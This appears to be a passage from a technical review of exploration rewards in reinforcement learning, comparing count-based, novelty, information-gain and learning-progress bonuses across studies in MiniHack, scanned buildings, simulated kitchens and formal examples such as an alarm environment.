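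Every agent in the MiniHack studies had the same kind of memory, a recurrent network called an LSTM. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, published in August 2026, examines whether this choice affects the results. The researchers trained agents with no bonus, E3B or NovelD, and combined each option with six networks: two older recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), three newer designs (RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2) and one network without memory. Each combination had ten runs. The bonus depended only on what the agent observed, not on what its network remembered.

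The first task was to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so the agent could find it by trial and error if it remembered where it had gone wrong. When the only reward was for success, every network with a memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. Adding the E3B bonus raised this to 56% for RetNet and 63% for GatedDeltaNet, but only to 18% for GRU and 17% for LSTM. For the network without a memory, the bonus reduced success from 6% to almost zero.

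The bonus leads the agent to try new tiles, but this helps only if the network can remember the results. Many older comparisons of exploration bonuses used a single network, often an LSTM, so a bonus that appeared weak in those comparisons might have done better with a different memory.

The researchers also changed the task reward in three ways:

- The "aligned" version also gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the hidden path.
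- The "distractor" version also gave a tiny reward for re-entering tiles the agent already knew.
- The "penalty" version took away 1/128 for each step off the path.

These are the success rates for RetNet, which gained a lot from the bonus, and GRU, which gained little:

| Task reward | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B | RetNet, NovelD | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | GRU, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
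| Success only | 16% | 56% | 53% | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Aligned | 75% | 61% | 78% | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| Distractor | 7% | 55% | 53% | 3% | 18% | 18% |
| Penalty | 0% | 55% | 57% | 0% | 17% | 13% |

The distractor version tests the problem with movement rewards under controlled conditions. Each return to a known tile earns 0.1/128, or about 0.0008. With the discount factor of 0.995, collecting this reward forever would be worth at most 0.16. Reaching the goal after 50 steps is worth 0.78, so the best policy is still to cross the grid. Even so, success without a bonus fell to between 2% and 7% for every network with a memory. Pacing was worth more than the goal in the earlier Pokémon example, but here it was worth much less and still prevented most of the agents from learning the task.

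Either bonus removed this effect, so the benefit of rewarding new tiles outweighed the harm from rewarding old ones. Either bonus also removed the effect of the penalty, under which agents without a bonus learned to stay on tiles they knew were safe until time ran out. NovelD's average bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty for a wrong step, but it worked as well as E3B's, which was 2.6 times the size. A bonus may only need to keep the agent from settling on doing nothing, and apparently doesn't have to be larger than the penalty the agent risks by exploring.

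When the task reward already guided the agent along the path, E3B reduced success by 8 to 14 percentage points for four of the five networks with a memory. NovelD interfered less, probably because it rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode, while E3B gives some reward at every step. A designer who already has an informative task reward may therefore do better with a bonus that stops after the first visit to each state, or no bonus at all.

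The other two tasks produced different patterns. In one, the agent had to look at an object near the start and choose the matching side of a distant junction, where guessing would succeed half the time. In the version with a narrow view, E3B raised GRU's success rate from 50% to 92% and LSTM's from 50% to 98%. The agent had to search for the object but then remember only one fact, which even the older networks could do. In the other task, the agent watched a sequence of ten symbols and repeated it backwards. Its actions couldn't change which symbols it saw, so it had nothing to explore, and neither bonus changed the results by more than eight percentage points.

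These results support the earlier finding that episodic counts can help where exploration is necessary, but here the benefit also depended on memory and the task reward. The study used small tasks with one learning algorithm and did not test persistent counts. It also did not vary the feature being counted, so it doesn't show whether a better memory would change how counting positions compares with counting messages.

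### Places, views and objects in scanned buildings

A reward for places may also lead an agent to objects, since objects are usually spread around a building. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, tested this with simulated robots in scans of real buildings. They gave all the robots the same sensors, network and training procedure, and compared four rewards:

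- The "curiosity" reward was the error in the robot's prediction of what would happen next.
- The "novelty" reward was a graded visit count, 1/√n, for squares of floor up to half a metre wide.
- The "coverage" reward was for seeing parts of the building, whether or not the robot went there.
- The "reconstruction" reward was for getting better at predicting what the robot would see from other locations.

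The researchers measured how much area each robot saw, how many objects it came close to with a clear view, and how many landmarks it found. Only the last two are counts. A landmark was a view with something distinctive in it, such as a colourful painting. The researchers divided each result by the best result of a program that knew the building's layout in advance.

They used two collections of buildings. The first, the Active Vision Dataset, contains small, cluttered spaces with an average of 10 square metres to walk in. The second, Matterport3D, has large buildings with an average of 516. In the large buildings, the robots covered the following share of the area that the program with the layout covered:

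| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Graded count of places | 62% |
| Heading for the edge of the known map (no learning) | 58% |
| Coverage | 52% |
| Reconstruction | 51% |
| Imitating the program with the layout | 45% |
| Prediction error | 32% |

The place count was also the best method for finding objects in these buildings, although it uses no information about objects. In the small spaces, it did worse than coverage and reconstruction, which favour informative viewpoints. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that choosing a good viewpoint matters less in large, open rooms. In a cluttered room, a step to one side can bring many hidden things into view.

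The place count also had an advantage in large buildings because it keeps rewarding the robot for places it has already visited. A strict coverage reward gives nothing for seeing the same area twice. If a robot starts in the middle of a large building and explores one half, it has no incentive to cross the familiar part to reach the other half. The researchers therefore used a smoother version that averages 1/√n over everything in view, where n is the number of times the robot has seen each part. The share of landmarks found rose only from 57% to 60% in the small spaces and from 34% to 35% in the large buildings, which is within the variation between runs.

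Place counts also depend on knowing where the robot is. When the researchers added errors to the robot's estimates of its own movement during training, most of the learned methods got worse, because the errors affected their rewards as well as their maps. The coverage reward was the most robust.

Later work has changed the assessment of memory and surprise more than that of place counts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the prediction-error reward worked better when it used the robot's memory instead of single images, and suggested that better memories might improve it further. In 2026, Goli and colleagues supported this with a simulated drone, which explored much better when its reward came from a lasting 3D model of the building. They measured the surfaces the drone saw, not the objects it found, so they did not retest the link between places and objects.

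The object scores may also make that link look stronger than it is. In these tests, a robot counts as finding an object if it comes close enough to see it. It doesn't have to touch or recognise the object, or notice that it has seen others of the same kind. A robot that walks past twenty identical chairs can therefore score higher than one that finds a chair, a piano and an oven.

### Rewarding interactions with objects

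In *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2020) set their agents the harder goal of discovering what they could do with the objects in simulated kitchens. The kitchens contain 69 classes of object, and the possible actions are taking, putting down, opening, closing, slicing, turning on and turning off. Some actions work only under certain conditions. For example, an agent can slice an apple only if it is holding a knife.

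The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time an action succeeds on an object, and nothing for repeating that action on the same object. Opening and closing a drawer therefore earns 2 in total, however many times the agent does it. This is an all-or-nothing count, like the one for first visits, but φ returns an action and an object instead of a position.

Nagarajan and Grauman compared this with separate rewards for new locations, new objects and prediction errors. The object reward required the agent to approach an object and centre it in view, but not to use it. Agents trained to reach new locations or objects would have had little reason to try the interactions, so the researchers made them try all seven automatically whenever they reached a new location or object.

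In kitchens they had not seen in training, the agents with the interaction reward discovered 1.33 times as many interactions as the best of the other methods, and they matched that method's final result in 42% fewer steps. But that method had help from the rule, so its result does not show how much an agent would learn to do with objects if its only incentive were to reach them.

The comparison also changes more than the reward. The agents with the interaction reward learned to predict which parts of an image would respond to each action and used these predictions to decide what to try. After opening one cupboard, for example, an agent could guess that other things with handles might open too. Versions with these predictions discovered more interactions than versions without them, so the reward alone does not explain the whole advantage.

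The interactions prepared the agents for other tasks. When the researchers trained them further on jobs with several steps, such as washing something in the sink, their success rates improved by up to 16%. These jobs require an agent to do more than reach objects, and an agent that visits every cupboard without trying to open one does not learn that they open.

The interaction count still treats each object separately. In a kitchen with five identical cupboards, opening and closing all five earns a total reward of 10, although the agent may learn nothing about cupboards after the second. A count of newly familiar types with k = 2 could give one reward for opening and one for closing, each after the action had worked on two different cupboards. The agent would then have more reason to move on to the oven.

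### New memories against newly familiar types

None of these experiments compares a new-memory reward with a newly-familiar-type reward. Savinov and colleagues compare new memories with first visits in their mazes, and the other studies above compare positions with messages, short records with long ones, and places with objects. All the count-based rewards in these experiments are highest at the first encounter.

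Two rewards come close, but both amount to a type count with a threshold of 1, so neither shows what a higher threshold would do. The first counts MiniHack messages, which can stand for kinds of event because "The door opens!" is the same for every door. The second comes from an earlier system, mentioned by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, that learned to visit as many classes of object as possible.

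A comparison would need at least three versions of the same agent. One would earn a reward for each new object, one for the first object of each type, and one for the kth object of each type. With only the first and last versions, a difference in results could come from either the grouping into types or the delay before the reward.

The simulated kitchens would be a reasonable place to try this, because the simulator can supply both the identity and the class of each object. But a kitchen usually has only one fridge and one sink, so with k = 2 the record would have to carry over between kitchens.

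## Whether a discovery count measures learning

A newly-familiar-type count with k = 2 rewards an agent for coming near a second piano, even if the agent can't predict anything more about pianos than before. The count records that the agent met something, whereas learning means that the agent can now predict or do something it couldn't before. Discovery and learning often go together, because an agent can't learn much about things it never meets, and designers who reward discoveries rely on that link.

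### The case for counting

Counts take little computation. A first-visit count needs one table and one addition per step, while a reward for learning usually needs at least one extra neural network trained alongside the agent.

Counts are also easy to check. For each reward on the 21-move tour, anyone can check the log to see whether the agent had just met its second stone, tree or mushroom. If an agent is collecting useless messages, their names appear in the log. To check a learning-progress reward of 0.03, an auditor would need the agent's predictive model from before and after the update. Another network with the same experiences would have produced a different number.

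An agent also can't inflate a permanent count by forgetting things and relearning them, though it could in principle earn a learning-progress reward again that way.

A discovery count's weakness is that it doesn't depend on the agent's knowledge. If a fault stopped every update to the agent's predictive model, the agent would still receive a reward of 1 for its second stone.

### Information gain

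To calculate information gain, the change that an observation makes to the agent's model, the simulated agents of Gruaz and colleagues first estimate where each action leads. If an agent has tried an action N times, and C of those tries led to a particular state, its estimate of the probability of reaching that state is

(C + 1/n) / (N + 1)

where n is the number of states. Before the first try, every state has the same probability. After each try, the agent updates its estimates, and Gruaz and colleagues set the reward to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

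sum over states of old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

Suppose there are 100 states and an action always leads to the same one, which the agent can't reach in any other way. With natural logarithms, the formula gives the following rewards, shown next to the graded count 1/√N for the state:

| Try | Information gain | Graded count |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.058 | 0.71 |
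| 10th | 0.0005 | 0.32 |
| 100th | below 0.000001 | 0.10 |

The agent has almost nothing left to learn from the action after two tries, but the graded count still gives nearly a third as much reward on the tenth try as it gave on the first.

If the action leads to one of two states at random, information gain falls more slowly. It is about 0.004 on the tenth try and 0.00005 on the hundredth, because the estimates settle near one half. Surprise, the negative logarithm of the estimated probability, stays near 0.69 no matter how often the agent tries the action.

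An agent that sees images has no list of states, so it would instead need a probability distribution over the possible settings of its model. Hou and colleagues note that the usual tools for this, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, replaces the probability distribution with two ordinary networks. The first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Its error, ε, is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observations. The second network predicts how large ε would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is

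predicted old error − actual new error

If the second network predicts a mean squared error of 0.08 and the updated model's error is 0.04, the reward is log 0.08 − log 0.04 = 0.69. If the agent watches static and the error is about 0.5 before and after the update, the reward averages zero, though single frames can earn slightly more or less. The reward depends only on the ratio of the two errors, so halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one.

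A simpler design would keep the old model and run it on the same frame. Hou and colleagues show that this comparison can be negative even when the data were informative, so they use an expected error instead. They also prove that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise. Because it gives only a lower limit on the reward, it doesn't show that a larger reward always means more information.

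In the first test, one image of a handwritten digit always led to the same next image, and another led to a random digit. The learning-progress reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The reward from AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to fall to zero and was higher for the random digits until then. The reward from EDT, a new-memory method based on the number of steps between observations, stayed higher for the random digits.

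The second test used a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In the plain maze, EDT did best, with 1,276 places. Learning progress did best in the two versions with distractions, with 1,434 places when a wall showed flickering pixels and 1,340 when an idle action showed a random photograph. Learning progress's reported average over the three versions implies about 1,269 places in the plain maze, so it nearly matched EDT there and visited more places with the distractions than without them.

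The third test shows a drawback more clearly. The agent drives a car in a valley and is scored on the share of 100 combinations of position and speed it reaches. In the noisy version, one extra action freezes the car and returns random numbers.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| New memories (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
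| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction errors (ICM) | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Of the seven methods tested, learning progress came fifth without noise and first with it. Its lead over the disagreement method may be due to chance, because there were only five runs and its results varied widely.

In a test that gave Atari games two extra idle actions that showed random photographs, an agent rewarded for learning progress lost 3.9% of its score in Space Invaders. The method that scored highest without the photographs scored nothing once they were added. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for learning progress began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

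These tests are good evidence that learning progress resists noise. They don't show that it beats a well-chosen count, because Hou and colleagues did not test one. The photographs would not have affected a count of true positions either.

### Visiting every state without learning the map

Gruaz and colleagues measured coverage and learning separately, so their results show where the two differ. Each environment had 100 states arranged as corridors and four rooms. The agents explored for 2,000 steps in 50 versions of each class of environment.

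| Class | Special feature | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Novelty, surprise and information gain discover states about equally fast |
| Sink | 50 extra one-way routes into one room | Novelty discovers states fastest |
| Source | 50 extra one-way routes out of one room | Surprise and information gain build more accurate models than novelty |
| Stochastic | Partly random moves in one room | Surprise keeps agents in that room, so they visit states unevenly |
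| Mixed | One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain build more accurate models than novelty |

In the source environment, an agent can visit nearly every state and still not know where many of the 50 extra routes lead. To learn this, it has to return to the same room repeatedly, but a novelty reward makes the room less attractive with each visit.

Information gain has the opposite problem in the sink environment. It rewards the agent for learning what every action does, and many of the untried actions take the agent back to the sink. Learning where they lead improves its model but delays the discovery of new states.

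The layout of the corridors also matters. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states and building a model when Gruaz and colleagues arranged the states outside the sink in a single line, but among the worst when they arranged those states as a branching tree. At a junction, a novelty-seeking agent may take a known route to a rarely visited state and leave another branch untried. The ten-image puzzle that Xu and colleagues gave to people was a line with a sink, so their finding that people seek novelty may not carry over to branching environments.

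The combination of novelty and information gain worked well with equal weights in 135 other classes of environment, and also when the agents had task rewards to collect.

Novelty, surprise and information gain lead to different behaviour once the agent knows the environment. Gruaz and colleagues show that novelty then favours visiting all states equally often, while surprise favours places where outcomes are most random. Information gain falls to zero everywhere, so an agent rewarded for it moves at random unless it has a task.

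### Ice, lava and moving walls

Real learning can also be useless or dangerous. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) built a grid world with ordinary floor, slippery ice that moves the agent unpredictably, and lava that ends the episode. Their novelty reward is the negative logarithm of a state's share of all visits. It depends only on how often the agent has been there, so the agent earns the same reward for a patch of ice as for a patch of floor it has visited equally often.

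They compared novelty with information gain and empowerment, which rewards an agent for being where its actions have many different, predictable results. The first agents received their exact position and direction and explored for 10,000 steps.

The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide, and sometimes slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, but it also never left its starting state. Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths, because the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it had little control there.

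The second set of agents used Dreamer, a system that learns its own compressed description of what it sees. The novelty reward was based on counts of these descriptions, and the agents trained with it had the least varied observations and actions of all. The descriptions kept changing slightly during training, so agents were rewarded again for familiar scenes whose descriptions had changed. They could raise the count by going back and forth between a few states.

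Information gain also failed when walls moved at random. The agents watched the walls and rarely reached the goal. The formula probably explains this. Mantiuk and colleagues calculated information gain for Dreamer as the difference between the description the model predicted and the one it formed after seeing the image. This difference measures how wrong the prediction was rather than how much the model improved, so, like surprise, it never fades for random events.

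Mantiuk and colleagues then tested the agents in new layouts with only a task reward. Earlier training with novelty or information gain had prepared agents best for predictable worlds, while training with empowerment had prepared them best for random ones. Combining information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

A reward called "information gain" may therefore not measure learning, and even a reward that does measure learning can lead the agent to learn the wrong things.

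### The alarm environment

The strongest formal objection to counts comes from Viteri and colleagues, who compare policies by the evidence an agent ends up with. Suppose someone has the record from one policy and can roll dice, but doesn't know which of several possible worlds the agent was in. If that person can produce records that match what a second policy would have collected, whichever world is the real one, the first policy's evidence can replace the second's. If the second policy's evidence can't also replace the first's, the first policy explores strictly better.

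Their alarm machine works as follows:

1. The agent first chooses to inspect the machine or to press one of two play buttons. This choice fixes the mode for good.
2. Inspection shows a digit that tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, in a random colour. A play button shows a random digit and colour.
3. From then on, the display and the alarm take turns. In play mode, the agent's button sets the digit and the machine picks a random colour. After inspection, the display stays blank.
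4. On the alarm's turns, the agent observes whether it rings. It rings at most once, and the agent's choices don't affect it.

Inspection is strictly better by this standard. Someone with an inspector's record can recreate the display by tossing coins, because the display's rule is known. But nobody can recover the inspector's answer from a record of play. After any number of silent turns, the record looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so any method of guessing must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

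The count bonus gives each observation one of four labels, one for each combination of digit and colour. The nth occurrence of a label earns 1/√n, as in the graded count. A blank display and a silent alarm have the same label, so an inspector sees that label every time except possibly for the first answer and a single ring.

Over 64 steps, an inspector therefore earns at most 1 + 1 + (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√62), or about 16.4. An agent that always presses the second play button sees 32 active displays, split between two colours, as well as the silent alarm. Most of its observations are spread over three labels, and the reward for a label is higher when that label is less common, so the agent typically earns about 23 in total. It earns at least 19.9 even if every colour comes out the same.

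A policy that inspects even occasionally can raise its expected bonus by playing instead, whatever it does after inspecting, so no policy that maximises the bonus ever inspects. Over H steps, the inspector's total bonus rises roughly as 2√H and the player's as 3.4√H, so the gap grows with time. Viteri and colleagues prove the result for every horizon of 64 steps or more. They chose 64 for convenience, so the result may also hold for shorter horizons.

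The failure could be due to the feature function, since four labels are a crude description of an answer about the future, but changing the feature would not fix some other popular rewards. With any discount factor between 0 and 1, policies that maximise surprise skip the inspection because the random colours stay unpredictable. Policies that maximise empowerment skip it because the play buttons control the digit.

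A reward for visiting places evenly can fail in the same way. In another example, an agent can either take a test that sends it to one of two rooms, depending on an unknown fact, or go to a random room. It then stays in that room. Choosing at random spreads visits evenly over many runs, so every policy that maximises the evenness of visits chooses at random and never learns the fact.

### Which rewards favour the informative action

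In the alarm environment, rewarding information gain leads the agent to inspect for any finite horizon and any discount factor between 0 and 1. Inspecting gives the agent a large update at once, while watching the alarm gives it many small updates later. This preference disappears if the agent has unlimited time and no discounting. Every policy then gains two bits in total, because even an agent that skips the inspection becomes nearly certain after a long silence that the alarm will never ring.

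Other measures of changing beliefs can favour learning less. Viteri and colleagues imagine four unknown facts, each equally likely to be true or false. One action reveals all four at once. The other reveals three, one at a time, and the agent never learns the fourth. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward for each change in belief | Four facts at once | Three facts in turn |
|---|---|---|
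| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger distance | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The last two measures give more for three small updates than for one complete answer, so an agent can earn more by learning less.

With information gain or the Brier reward, a strictly better way of exploring always earns strictly more if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent starts by giving each one nonzero probability, and the rewards aren't discounted. This guarantee extends to some infinite collections of worlds under further conditions. It also assumes that the agent updates exactly over a complete list of possibilities, which an agent that learns from images doesn't have.

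This guarantee does not automatically extend to learning progress. Viteri and colleagues examine a related reward, compression progress, which an agent earns by finding a shorter description of its past observations. In their example, one of two buttons reveals an unknown fact and the other shows a random bit. Either result then repeats for ever. The two histories have the same statistical pattern, so a compressor with no information about which button is which can't favour the informative one. For any such compressor, the buttons can be wired so that pressing the uninformative one earns the maximum reward.

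The paper also constructs a score that works for any collection of possible worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted average of errors, where each error measures how badly the agent's record would reproduce an experiment the agent could have done. A strictly better way of exploring always scores higher.

Viteri and colleagues prove that no general algorithm can calculate such a score to any desired precision for every computable policy, even with only two simple possible worlds. The score can be calculated for short plans, but the amount of calculation grows very fast as plans get longer. With two actions and two possible observations per step, their planning study used 128 possible three-step plans to choose policies and 32,768 four-step plans to test them. There would be more than two billion five-step plans.

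In that study, policies chosen for the lowest average error beat policies chosen by the Brier reward on the four-step test in 18 of 22 sets of worlds, tied in two and lost in two. Viteri and colleagues designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with a success criterion fixed in advance produced no wins. There is no evidence yet that the score would help an agent that has to learn by trial and error.

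### When k examples are enough

Viteri and colleagues don't analyse counts of familiar types, so applying their objection to such counts is an inference. Suppose the four labels are the types, each occurrence is a new instance, and k = 2. After inspection, only the label for blanks and silence can occur twice, so the agent earns at most 1. An agent that plays with both buttons eventually earns 4. The best policy over a long horizon therefore skips the inspection again, even with unlimited time and no discounting, where the graded count no longer favours either choice.

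Better categories would not be enough to fix this. Even if a designer made "answer about the alarm" its own type, the agent would see only one such answer and earn nothing for it at k = 2. The grid's only well had the same problem. Any threshold above 1 gives no reward for evidence that appears only once, however informative it is.

For types with many instances, reaching the threshold indicates learning only if k examples are enough to learn the type. Two may be enough for stones that all behave alike, just as two tries were almost enough for the predictable action.

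The agent needs to meet many more mushrooms than stones if, as in the earlier example, a fifth of the mushrooms are poisonous and they all look the same. With k = 2, it will usually earn its reward before it has met a poisonous one. It would need about 60 mushrooms to estimate the poisonous share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, so a threshold of 2 is too low. But a threshold of 60 for every type would make the agent waste time on stones.

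Random pictures can't be learned, whatever the familiarity threshold k. If a fixed classifier labels them all "television picture", that type becomes familiar after k pictures, and the agent gets one reward without having learned anything. It gets no further reward for that type, so the count can limit the damage from noise without measuring learning.

An agent that only walks past stones doesn't learn what it can do with them. If the designer wants it to learn about lifting, a stone should count only when the agent has tried to lift it.

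A designer can check the choice of k without putting a learning measure into the reward. The designer sets aside some instances of each type and tests how well the agent's model predicts what will happen when the agent uses them, once after k training instances and again after many more. If the prediction errors for mushrooms are much lower the second time, k was too small for mushrooms.
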